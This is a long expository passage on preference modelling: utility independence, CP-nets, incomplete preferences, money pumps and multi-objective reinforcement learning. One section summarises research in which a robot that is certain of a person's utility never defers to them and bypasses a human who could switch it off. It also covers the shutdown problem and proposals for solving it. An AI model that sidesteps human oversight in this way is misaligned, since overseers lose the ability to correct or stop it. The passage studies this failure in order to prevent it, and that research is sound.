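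If the assumptions hold, the agent can generalise from four contexts, provided it knows how well each option serves each motive and can make enough comparisons in each context to work out the ratios between the weights. It visits one context where every need is low, one where every need is medium and one where every need is high. A fourth context, with at least one need at each level, lets it put the three sets of weights on the same scale. The agent can then calculate its preferences in the other 239 contexts. If an assumption is false, some of those preferences will be wrong, and the data from the four contexts may not reveal the error.

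### Why arbitrary choices cannot be compressed

Without such assumptions, a learner can do little better than learning every preference separately. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, studied the case where the context is the menu of available options. They asked how many rankings it takes to explain someone's choices from every possible menu, if each choice must be the best available option according to at least one ranking. Two rankings are enough for the diner in an example they take from Luce and Raiffa, who prefers chicken to steak but orders steak when frog's legs are also on the menu, perhaps because serving frog's legs suggests that the kitchen can cook steak well.

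For *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices. If *b* is an option the person does not choose from the full menu, we can write one ranking for every other option *a*, with *a* first and *b* second. Whenever the person chooses some *a*, the ranking headed by *a* explains it. Whenever the person chooses *b*, the menu must lack some option *x*, and the ranking headed by *x* puts *b* above everything else on the menu.

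Kalai and colleagues also proved that almost all patterns of choice require *N* − 1 rankings. Suppose *N* − 2 were enough. They can always be rearranged so that each has a different option at the top, which leaves two options that are never at the top. Let *a* be the one that is below the other in at least half of the rankings, and let *b* be the other. The person can never choose *a* from a menu that contains *a*, *b* and the top options of the rankings that place *a* above *b*, because in each ranking either the top option or *b* beats *a*. The number of such menus grows exponentially with *N*, and a random pattern of choices is very unlikely to avoid *a* in all of them. With 20 options, the bound in the proof implies that fewer than 19 rankings can explain fewer than 0.2% of patterns.

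The nine rankings in the construction contain almost no information about the person, because they fit every possible pattern of choices among the ten options except those in which the person takes *b* from the full menu. The information is in the list of which ranking applies to each of the 1,013 menus with at least two options. An arbitrary pattern of choices takes about 2,290 bits to write down, whereas a single ranking takes 22, and no coding scheme can substantially shorten more than a small fraction of the arbitrary patterns.

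The number of rankings is still a poor measure of how simple a pattern is. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows a one-line rule, but explaining their choices among 1,000 slices takes ten rankings. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale needs more than 9,400 rankings for 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude, noting that the diner's two rankings are convincing both because they are few and because it is easy to say when each applies. They call for research on "structured" explanations. In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, a person has several utility functions, and the menu affects how they combine. Under certain conditions on how they combine, five utility functions are generally enough for each "mistake", so the number needed grows with how irregular the choices are.

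### Computing values instead of storing them

The philosopher John Pollock reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluative Cognition* by considering memory. An agent that plans has to evaluate combinations of effects, since every plan has side effects as well as a goal. Pollock estimates that if 150 simple features of the world matter to a person, a complete preference ranking would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. This looks too high, because 150 features that are each present or absent form 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. But even a ranking of that size would not fit in the human brain, which can store only about 10⁹ bits by the estimate he cites.

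Pollock's alternative is to store one number for each feature, which takes about 300 numbers in his example, and add them to get the value of a combination. The agent stores a separate value for a combination only when the sum would be wrong. Suppose vanilla ice cream is worth 5, a dill pickle 1 and a walk 3. Eating the ice cream straight after the pickle is unpleasant, so the agent stores a value of 2 for that combination, which overrides the sum of 6. A plan that adds a walk to that combination is worth 2 + 3 = 5. When a value varies continuously, as the value of a drink does with thirst, the agent stores a function.

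This requires knowing how much each thing is worth, because ranks cannot be added. Someone who knows only that ice cream beats a walk and a walk beats a pickle cannot tell whether a walk and a pickle together beat ice cream. It also requires exceptions to be rare. A set of 150 features has 11,175 pairs and 551,300 triples, so an agent could store an exception for every pair but would struggle to learn one for every triple.

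### When values add up

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out when sums like Pollock's are justified in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). They describe an outcome by its attributes, such as how much food and water an animal has. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the agent's preferences between gambles on it stay the same whatever the levels of the others. Write *u*ᵢ for the utility of attribute *i* on its own, scaled from 0 to 1, and *k*ᵢ for its scaling constant. Different independence conditions then lead to three formulas for the overall utility *u*:

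- Additive: u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ
- Multiplicative: 1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)…(1 + kkₙuₙ)
- Multilinear: the additive formula plus a term for every pair of attributes, such as k₁₂u₁u₂, every triple, and so on up to all *n* together

The last column of the table gives the number of free parameters for five attributes with three levels each. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has 1.

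| Form | Condition | Scaling constants for *n* attributes | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Only the probabilities of each attribute's own levels matter, not how levels of different attributes occur together | n | 9 |
| Multiplicative | Every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest | n, which also determine k | 10 |
| Multilinear | Each single attribute is utility independent of the rest | 2ⁿ − 1 | 35 |
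| Unrestricted | None | None | 241 |

Even the additive form can make an agent's priorities depend on its needs. Suppose low, medium and high stores of either food or water have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1, and each resource has a scaling constant of 0.5. If the agent has little food and a medium amount of water, a meal that raises its food store by one level adds 0.35, while a drink that raises its water store by one level adds 0.15. If it has little water and a medium amount of food, the drink adds 0.35 and the meal adds 0.15. This shift in priority comes entirely from diminishing returns, and the agent never has to learn separate preferences for hunger and thirst.

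Other goals need an interaction between attributes. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, presents Keeney and Raiffa's example of a fire department that wants its two ladder trucks to arrive quickly. To test for independence, an analyst fixes the second truck's arrival at 6 minutes and asks what certain time for the first truck would be as good as an even chance of 1 or 5 minutes. The analyst then asks again with the second truck at 8 minutes. The same answer both times is evidence of independence. Each truck's utility runs from 0 for an immediate arrival to −1 for a 20-minute delay. Two further questions about trade-offs gave the formula

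u = 0.66u₁ + 0.19u₂ − 0.15u₁u₂.

The single interaction term therefore makes the weight on the second truck 0.19 − 0.15u₁, which rises from 0.19 when the first truck arrives immediately to 0.34 when it takes 20 minutes.

Checking the conditions can take less work than learning every preference. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* shows that, for n attributes, n assumptions are enough to guarantee that the utility function is multiplicative or additive. Each assumption involves only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on one, so a person can judge whether it is reasonable. The paper applies the method to a six-attribute problem about developing Mexico City's airport.

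But independence often fails. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, notes that if health and wealth are utility independent of each other, getting ill never changes a person's attitude to financial gambles. He describes a cancer patient whose caution about quality of life depends on how much money the patient has to spend. With 1 million dollars, Abbas's formula values a 50-50 gamble between the worst and best quality of life the same as a guaranteed 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200,000 dollars, the figure falls to 0.28. None of the three formulas can represent this patient, because in all of them the figure is the same at every level of wealth.

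### Storing conditional preferences

An agent can also store a ranking compactly without numbers. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, represent preferences as a network of conditional statements, each holding if everything else is equal. An arrow from one variable to another means the preferred value of the second depends on the value of the first.

Suppose the network's three variables are whether an animal is thirsty, whether it goes to the stream or the berry bushes, and whether it takes a covered or an open path. The network has four statements. The animal prefers not being thirsty to being thirsty. When thirsty, it prefers the stream to the bushes. When not thirsty, it prefers the bushes to the stream. It always prefers a covered path to an open one. The only arrow runs from thirst to destination.

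To find the best plan, the animal observes whether it is thirsty, then picks the destination it prefers in that state and the path it prefers. If it is thirsty, it goes to the stream by a covered path. To compare two plans, it looks for a series of single changes that leads from one to the other, with each change an improvement. For example, a thirsty animal that plans to go to the bushes by an open path can improve the plan by switching to the stream, then improve it again by switching to a covered path.

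For a thirsty animal, the statements rank five of the six pairs of plans. They do not rank the stream by an open path against the bushes by a covered path, because the first is better for thirst and the second for safety. The network records the direction of each preference but not how much danger the animal would accept for a drink. Pollock's storage argument therefore rules out an explicit list more clearly than it rules out rankings in general, but this compact ranking does not order the one pair where the motives conflict.

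*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that finding the best outcome takes time proportional to the size of the network when the arrows form no loops, whereas deciding whether one given outcome beats another is NP-hard. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case. The network grows with the number of variables that influence each preference. A preference that depends on two yes-or-no variables takes up to four statements, and one that depends on all five needs from the opening example could take 243.

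### Context that selects the relevant properties

In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) explain a person's choices with two components. One specifies which properties of the options the person cares about in each context. The other is a single ranking of combinations of properties that applies in every context. The person ignores the properties that don't matter in the current context and chooses the option whose remaining combination is ranked highest.

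William, a character in one example, is polite until he smells chocolate. Politeness here means not taking the last fruit of its kind. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. If someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, he takes the banana. His ranking puts any polite choice above any impolite one, and bigger fruit above smaller fruit within each group. The smell of chocolate makes him stop noticing whether a choice is polite, so he chooses by size alone.

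This allows predictions about new baskets. Suppose William faces one small orange, one big mango and one small chocolate-covered fig. No polite choice is available, so the basket differs from those he has seen. But politeness does not matter to him when there is chocolate, so he sees only small and big fruit, as he did before, and should take the mango. Dietrich and List also allow a bolder prediction. If background music made no difference to William's choices from baskets without chocolate, and nobody has observed music and chocolate together, they predict that he will choose as he does with chocolate alone. This prediction fails if music changes the effect of chocolate.

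If William takes the orange, that refutes this explanation of his choices but not the whole framework. The framework can be refuted only if the list of properties that might matter is fixed. It would then be refuted if William chose one of two options with identical properties and rejected the other, or if two contexts offered the same combinations of properties and he chose a different combination in each. If the list includes a property such as "being this banana in this basket", no choice can refute the framework, for the same reason that splitting outcomes by menu makes a utility theory unfalsifiable.

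Choices alone also cannot establish which properties matter in a context. Dietrich and List prove that for every explanation in which the relevant properties change between contexts, there is another that fits the same choices and keeps them constant. The two may lead to different predictions for new contexts. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, raises a related objection. Someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A preference for red cups explains the choice equally well, and Schwarz finds nothing informative in the theory about what makes taste the relevant property. Swapping the cup colours would distinguish the two explanations. Dietrich and List recommend favouring simple explanations and using other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons.

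The framework is better suited to recombining familiar properties than to predicting the effect of intermediate needs. It can predict choices in a new context only if the options look to the person like a set of options from an earlier one. The paper suggests relaxing this requirement where the ranking already identifies a best option. An animal that is somewhat hungrier than thirsty may face combinations of food and water that it has never ranked. A weighted sum can still rank them because it assumes more about how the amounts combine.

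### Learning without an explicit rule

A neural network may interpolate between needs without anyone specifying weights or independence conditions, so a designer may not have to write the rule down. But this works only if the contexts have something in common. If preferences in the 243 contexts were unrelated, the network could only guess in any context missing from its training data.

*Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) describes a model that makes its assumption about similarity explicit. The model stores no fixed utilities. It judges an option by averaging how acceptable that option was in remembered contexts, giving more weight to contexts whose menus overlap with the current one. Srivastava and Schrater choose menu overlap as a minimal assumption and allow that similarity could depend on other features. With this measure, if an animal always has the same ten options,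 every menu overlaps completely, so the model gives memories from hungry days no extra weight when the animal is hungry again.

In a neural network, the measure of similarity is implicit and depends on the network's inputs, its architecture, the training procedure and which features vary together in the training data. Suppose an agent is hungry every morning and thirsty every afternoon during training, and it observes both its needs and the time. A network that has learned "food in the morning" fits the data as well as one that has learned "food when hungry", but the two choose differently on the first morning when the agent is thirsty. Adding a few such mornings to the training data would distinguish the two rules, which no number of additional days with the original pattern could do.

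Flexibility helps where the simple rules are wrong. A network could learn from examples that the cancer patient's caution depends on money, whereas an additive formula would misrepresent the patient however much data it had. But because the network doesn't assume the independence conditions, its examples must cover enough combinations of health and money to show how the two interact.

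## What a partial order can and cannot decide

The thirsty animal's conditional preferences did not rank going to the stream by an open path against going to the bushes by a covered one. A partial order allows such gaps. It is a relation, "at least as good as", in which every option is at least as good as itself, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. (Mathematicians call this a preorder, and use "partial order" only when no two different options tie.) If A is at least as good as B but not the reverse, A is better. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two options are incomparable.

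Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent prefers neither option, but slightly improving one option can distinguish them. Suppose an agent prefers neither X (3 units of food, 1 of water) nor Y (1 of food, 3 of water), and let X+ be X with an extra 0.1 units of food. An agent that is indifferent between X and Y must prefer X+ to Y, since X+ is better than X and X is as good as Y. If the agent still has no preference between X+ and Y, then X and Y are incomparable. A utility function that represents every lack of preference as a tie cannot represent this agent, because it would have to assign X and X+ the same number as Y while also assigning X+ a higher number than X.

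The test can mislead when the agent cannot detect small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person with a single utility who cannot rank two options unless their utilities differ by more than some threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the options are worth 10 and 10.5, the person would notice the first improving to 11.2 but still could not rank it against the second. Any improvement of more than twice the threshold would let them rank the two. Under Pareto dominance, however, no amount of extra food makes X better than Y, because X still has less water.

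A lexicographic order, by contrast, has no gaps: an animal that puts food first prefers X to Y, because 3 is more than 1.

### Why a ranking may be missing

An agent may fail to rank two options because it knows too little about them. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists several such reasons, including obscure properties, lack of time and the amount of computation needed. More information or thought can then make a ranking possible. But an agent may also know everything relevant about both options and still have no settled view of how much water makes up for a unit of food. Its motives then conflict, and more facts about the options will not help it rank them.

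In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness, denying that rationality requires a person to rank all options. Drago and colleagues cite him for the view that forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose violates their rationality. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in some hard cases the two options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, parity, distinct from better, worse and equally good. A partial order leaves such options unranked, so it cannot distinguish parity from incomparability.

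Defenders of completeness often reply that people do choose in the end. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, saw that it is hard to tell indifference from incompleteness by observing choices. *Constructive Decision Theory* describes how he avoided the problem by using the relation "is not preferred to", which always holds in at least one direction. This makes completeness automatic, but transitivity can then fail. X+ is not preferred to Y, and Y is not preferred to X, so transitivity would imply that X+ is not preferred to X, but it is.

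What people say they prefer also changes over very short periods. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues against treating these changes as random errors around a complete ranking, because they vary systematically with how the options are presented. This is good evidence against a single stable ranking but weaker evidence for incompleteness, since a person with a complete ranking for each context would show the same pattern.

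### A set of utilities in place of one

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved what remains of expected utility theory when completeness goes. Suppose that preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity. Then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

A is at least as good as B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in *U*,

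where E[u(A)] is the expected utility of lottery A. If all the utilities in the set agree about every pair, the preferences are complete and one utility is enough, as the reward theorem requires. If they disagree about a pair, that pair is incomparable. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proved a related result for agents who are also unsure of the probabilities, whose preferences correspond to a convex set of expected utilities.

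Pareto dominance is the special case in which each objective supplies one utility. If the two utilities are the amounts of food and water, A is at least as good as B exactly when it has at least as much of both. Adding every nonnegative weighted sum of food and water to the set of utilities does not change this ordering, because B's weighted sum cannot exceed A's when A has at least as much of both.

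Removing utilities from the set changes the ranking. With a food weight of *w*, X scores 1 + 2*w*, Y scores 3 − 2*w*, and option Z, with 2 units of food and 5 of water, scores 5 − 3*w*. If *w* can be anything from 0 to 1, X is incomparable with both Y and Z. Suppose hunger restricts *w* to between 0.6 and 0.9. X now scores higher than Y at every remaining weight, but X and Z are still incomparable, because X scores higher than Z only when *w* is above 0.8. So a partial order can respond to context without exact weights, but something outside the order has to specify which range of weights goes with which degree of hunger.

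The theorem's treatment of gambles is open to dispute. Suppose one coin toss gives either 4 units of food or 4 of water. Another gives either 3 of food and 0.5 of water, or 0.5 of food and 3 of water. The first has an expected 2 units of each and the second only 1.75, so the first scores higher on every weighted sum. Yet no outcome of the first is better than any outcome of the second. Preferring the first therefore violates Negative Dominance, which permits a preference for one gamble over another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with independence whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and recommends giving up independence.

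Suppose a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds X and which holds Y, and someone then adds a little food to the left box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must prefer the left box, because it offers an even chance of an improved X or an improved Y, while the right box offers the same chances of the originals. Taking either box might still seem permissible, since their contents are incomparable however the coin landed. The multi-utility theorem also implies a preference for the left box, since no utility in the set ranks it lower and some rank it higher.

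### How little dominance decides

Suppose two options have independent random scores on each of *d* objectives, with no ties. The first is ahead on any one objective with probability 1/2, so it is ahead on all of them with probability (1/2)^d. The second has the same chance, so one option dominates the other with probability 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d). The last column of the table gives the average number of undominated options out of ten.

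| Objectives | Chance that dominance ranks a random pair | Undominated options out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 9.9 |

Real objectives are seldom independent. For two normally distributed objectives, the chance that dominance ranks a random pair of options rises from one-half to two-thirds if the objectives' correlation is 0.5, and falls to one-third if it is −0.5. Negative correlation is common where motives compete for the same time or money, so dominance tends to rank the fewest pairs in the cases where the agent most needs guidance.

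An agent with five motives can use dominance to discard about two options in ten. The partial order gives no reason to choose among the rest. If the set of utilities is the same in every context, the same options remain whether the agent is hungry or thirsty.

### Planning with unranked goals

Plans with uncertain results raise a further problem, because a ranking of outcomes has to be turned into a ranking of probabilities of outcomes. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, study this problem using the example of a bee robot that pollinates Bob's garden. The robot has a limited battery, and the weather and a bird may interfere. Tulips have a short life, so Bob most wants the robot to pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other type of flower. The worst outcome is that it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Bob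 ranks two outcomes between these, pollinating only tulips and pollinating two types without starting with the tulips, but he cannot rank them against each other.

Bob's goals concern the order of events, so Rahmani and colleagues write them in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "next" and "until". An algorithm converts the formulas into a finite-state machine that tracks which outcome the robot's history would count as if it ended now. Suppose the robot has two policies with the following chances of each outcome.

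| Policy | Tulips first, then another | Two types, tulips not first | Tulips only | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Steady | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Rahmani and colleagues use three ways of comparing such policies. The weak order compares, for each outcome, the chances of doing at least that well. It ranks the ambitious policy higher, because that policy has a 40% chance of the best outcome instead of 30% and the two tie on the other comparisons. The weak* order compares the chances of avoiding each outcome and everything worse. It ranks the steady policy higher, because that policy avoids the worst outcome 70% of the time instead of 60% and the two again tie on the other comparisons. The strong order requires a policy to do at least as well on both kinds of comparison, so it leaves these two unranked. If Bob's ranking covered every pair of outcomes,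 the three orders would agree. Because it doesn't, somebody must choose how to extend it to policies, and that choice can reverse the result.

Once Bob has picked an order, choosing a policy becomes a multi-objective planning problem. Each comparison supplies an objective, such as the probability of avoiding the worst outcome. Rahmani and colleagues prove that any Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is undominated under the chosen order. Existing planning software can find such policies, but there may be many, and the robot can follow only one.

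### Ways to finish the choice

The context can supply the missing comparisons. If hunger sets the weight on food to 0.9, the hungry animal ranks X above Z and can rank every other pair too. The choice then depends on the animal's needs, but this requires the same rule for setting weights that a scalar reward would.

An agent can also keep to a default. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a rule, proposed by the economist Truman Bewley, under which a decision-maker abandons the default only for something they prefer to it. An animal already at the berry bushes would stay there until going to the stream was better according to every utility in its set. With the same needs, it would stay at the stream if it had started there. The rule makes the choice depend on where the animal starts, which is the wrong circumstance to respond to if the aim is to drink when thirsty.

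A cautious rule can also complete the order. The agent scores each option by the lowest value that any utility in the set gives it, and picks the option with the highest score. With food weights between 0.6 and 0.9, X scores 2.2 and Z scores 2.3, so the animal chooses Z. But this rule can lose distinctions that the partial order made. If the utilities are the amounts of food and water, then 3 units of food with 1 of water scores the same as 2 of food with 1 of water, although the first option dominates. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* finds a general conflict between caution and respect for every strict preference in the original order. Applying dominance first, and comparing minimums only for the remaining pairs, does not fully resolve the conflict. An option with 1 of food and 5 of water would then tie with both of the others, even though one of them is better than the other.

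Finally, an agent can ask a person. This takes the person's time and only postpones the problem if the person cannot rank the options either. Benavoli and colleagues note that much human behaviour fits a two-stage procedure: people first discard dominated options, then apply a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. What the agent learns from people's answers depends on whether they may say that they have no ranking.

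### Learning from a refusal to rank

Drago and colleagues let the expert give that answer. They assume that each stretch of behaviour has a hidden utility for each of *d* objectives, and that the expert's answer depends on the differences in utility, δ₁, …, δ_d, between the two stretches. The most likely answer must be "the first is better" when the first has much higher utility on every objective, and "the second is better" when the second does. It must be "equally good" when all the differences are zero, and "incomparable" when each stretch has much higher utility than the other on at least one objective.

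Their model extends the Bradley-Terry model, the usual one for human comparisons, in which the chance of preferring an option rises with its advantage in utility. Each answer gets a score:

- The first is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- The second is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: β + γ√d × (standard deviation of the differences)

The probability of an answer is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. α and β describe how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive the expert is to conflict. In an example where the two utilities are food and water, α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.7. X is 2 higher than Y on food and 2 lower on water, and the expert answers "incomparable" 66% of the time. Z is 1 higher than Y on food and 2 higher on water, so the expert says that Z is better 56% of the time and "incomparable" 21%.

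Training chooses the utilities that minimise a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expert's actual answers. If a loss is convex (bowl-shaped), any low point an algorithm finds is the lowest. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a loss that is convex for all four answers.

The contradiction appears even along a single line, on which the first stretch gains as much on food as it loses on water. At both far ends "incomparable" is the most likely of the four answers, so its probability is at least 1/4 and its loss stays bounded. A convex function bounded along a whole line must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability *p* everywhere on it. "Equally good" is more likely than *p* in the middle and less likely at the ends, so by convexity its probability falls to zero in both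 directions. That leaves the two preference answers to share 1 − *p* at each end. They cannot both be constant, because the four probabilities add up to 1 and "equally good" varies. A probability that varies along the line and has a convex loss falls to zero in at least one direction, and at that end the other preference has all of 1 − *p*. "Incomparable" is still the most likely answer there, so *p* must exceed 1/2. But "equally good" is more likely than *p* in the middle, so the probabilities there would add up to more than 1.

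In practice, an algorithm may return a poor fit. Drago and colleagues bound the error of such a fit, but the bound includes a term that grows with how often the expert says "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that avoids this by solving a finite number of convex problems. Whether an efficient method exists for three is an open question.

The number of objectives can also be hard to determine, though Drago and colleagues take it as given. Finding the smallest number of utilities whose agreement reproduces a finite partial order is NP-hard, and even deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete.

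Even if we knew exactly how the expert answers, we could not always recover the separate objectives, because the model depends only on the sum of the differences and on how spread out they are. With two objectives, the data identify each one up to swapping their labels and up to the strength of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many rotated sets of objectives fit equally well. The agent can still find the best policy for equal weights, because the sum is the same in every set. But if the learned objectives are unknown mixtures of food, water and safety, nobody can tell the agent to give food more weight when it is hungry. This limits context-sensitive choice more seriously than the shape of the loss does. Separate feedback on each objective, which some other methods collect, would remove the ambiguity.

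### When people must give an answer

Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens without the "incomparable" label. They assume that a person has two utilities and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. Suppose the weight on food averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. By their formula, this person chooses X over Y 84% of the time but practically always chooses Z over Y. The choices vary only where the motives conflict, but a machine that assumes a single utility will treat that variation as error.

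They argue that this matters for safety, using a game in which a robot can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. The robot aims only to maximise the person's utility, which it infers from the person's preferences. It loses nothing by deferring if the person never errs, but if the person sometimes errs and the robot is certain of the person's utility, deferring is never the best action, because it only gives the person a chance to make a mistake. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that estimated the utility without any measure of uncertainty never deferred. Forced comparisons can therefore lead a robot to bypass a rational person it mistakes for an unreliable one.

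When a rational person may report that options are incomparable and the robot compares actions by dominance, deferring to that person is never dominated. But other actions may also be undominated, and the robot then needs some further reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues state that their results assume utilitarianism, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning, and they do not fully endorse utilitarianism.

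The same paper treats the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the instruction. The paper assumes that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task, and shows that the agent can then comply with both "shut down" and "stay on" only if the value it places on shutting down depends on which instruction it has received. Training data that omit the instruction would teach it to favour whichever outcome people chose more often. A fixed bonus for compliance is also not enough, because a bonus of 100 outweighs one task worth 60 but not two. The paper instead proposes giving compliance strict priority over the task, which is a lexicographic ranking and leaves no pair of options unranked.

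### Can an agent with gaps be exploited?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem. The proposal revived an older worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences will make trades that leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers X+ to X but has no preference between Y and either of them. If it starts with X+, it may trade X+ for Y and then Y for X. This sequence of trades, called a money pump, leaves it with X when it could have kept X+.

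One defence is to refuse any trade that is not a definite improvement. John Wentworth once regarded this as sufficient, and suggested modelling the agent as a committee of utility maximisers in which every member has a veto. He withdrew that view in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with Lorell. In their example, John and David share a pizza and are sometimes offered a swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If no direct swap from mushroom to pepperoni is offered, they can be stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

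Both do better if they agree beforehand to give up those vetoes. When each swap happens equally often, the swaps together replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which is worth 1 more to each of them. If the swap that David dislikes would happen twice as often as the other, they can toss a coin when they sign the agreement to decide whether David gives up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar bargain is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between either of them and some third option C. They show that a utility function can represent the preferences if there is no such triple. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

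They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. The committee members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. The members also need to agree on how likely each offer is. In more realistic markets, an agent may accept a worse pizza to trade it for a better one later, so the value of each pizza changes over time.

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that incomplete preferences alone do not make an agent exploitable. The agent in the money pump is exploited because it judges each trade in isolation. It could instead look ahead, compare whole plans, and exclude any that an available alternative strictly dominates. The plan that ends with X is then excluded because the agent could have kept X+. The agent may still keep X+, or trade it for Y and stop. Petersen proves that an agent following a rule of this kind, called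 Dynamic Strong Maximality, never adopts a plan that another available plan strictly dominates. With suitable forms of planning, the result also holds under uncertainty.

But once the agent has traded X+ for Y, it must refuse X as if it preferred Y, although it has no preference between the two. Petersen argues that many such choices would not gradually give the agent a complete ranking if it knew what decisions might lie ahead. Both plans were permissible at the start, and carrying one out does not make it preferable. The agent is like a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. If the agent meets decisions it had not foreseen, past choices can remove some of its freedom. But if the options fall into groups, with every pair inside a group comparable and no pair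 across groups, the agent can always choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are groups. These results for unforeseen decisions do not cover chance events.

A commenter on Petersen's article objects that the rule only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then acts as if its preferences were complete. This objection has a mathematical basis. If the agent has finitely many utilities and may randomise between plans, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of them, so an observer who saw only one plan carried out could describe the agent with fixed weights. But the agent's preferences did not determine those weights, and an identical agent might pick a plan that fits different ones.

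Both sides therefore accept that a competent agent will avoid dominated plans, so it does not need to complete its preferences merely to escape exploitation. An undominated plan may still not be good enough. An animal that commits to a food weight of 0.5 before it knows whether it will be hungry or thirsty cannot be money-pumped, but it will be indifferent between X and Y on a day when it badly needs water. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their contracts may have to specify a policy that responds to new information instead of a fixed ranking.

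## Vector rewards and the rules that combine them

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) gives an agent an explicit rule for choosing between two options when neither dominates the other. The agent learns how much reward each action will bring on each objective, then applies the rule to those amounts to choose an action.

### Learning a list of values

Many reinforcement learners estimate a Q-value for each action in each state. This is the return they expect if they take the action and follow their policy afterwards. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, describe an agent that instead learns a vector of values for each action, with one entry per objective. After each step, it updates the entry for objective *i* as follows:

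Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

*s* and *a* are the state and action, rᵢ is the reward on objective *i*, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent would choose there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the agent expected 2 units of food, received 1, and expects 3 more from the next state. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward it, from 2 to 2.17.

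The agent must use the same next action a′ for every objective. If the next state offers either 10 units of food or 10 of water, taking the best action for each objective separately would give an estimate of (10, 10), which no action can deliver. The combining rule selects a′, so it affects the values the agent learns as well as the actions it chooses.

If the rule will never change, the agent needs only one policy. If it might change, the agent can keep several and pick one when it knows the rule. An agent that will only ever use weighted sums can discard every policy that is not best for some set of weights. If the rule might be non-linear, it may need every undominated policy, which is usually a larger set. (A single network can also learn to act well for many different weights.)

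### A compromise that no weighted sum chooses

Suppose an animal can choose 10 units of food and no water, 4 units of each, or no food and 10 units of water. None of these outcomes dominates another. If food has weight *w* and water has weight 1 − *w*, the outcomes score 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least one half, so one of the extremes always scores at least 5, and an animal that maximizes the weighted sum never chooses 4 units of each.

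The minimum rule, which scores an option by its worst objective, does choose it.

| Rule | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, food 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Either extreme |
| Weighted sum, food 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | (10, 0) |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 0 | (4, 4) |
| Maximum | 10 | 4 | 10 | Either extreme |

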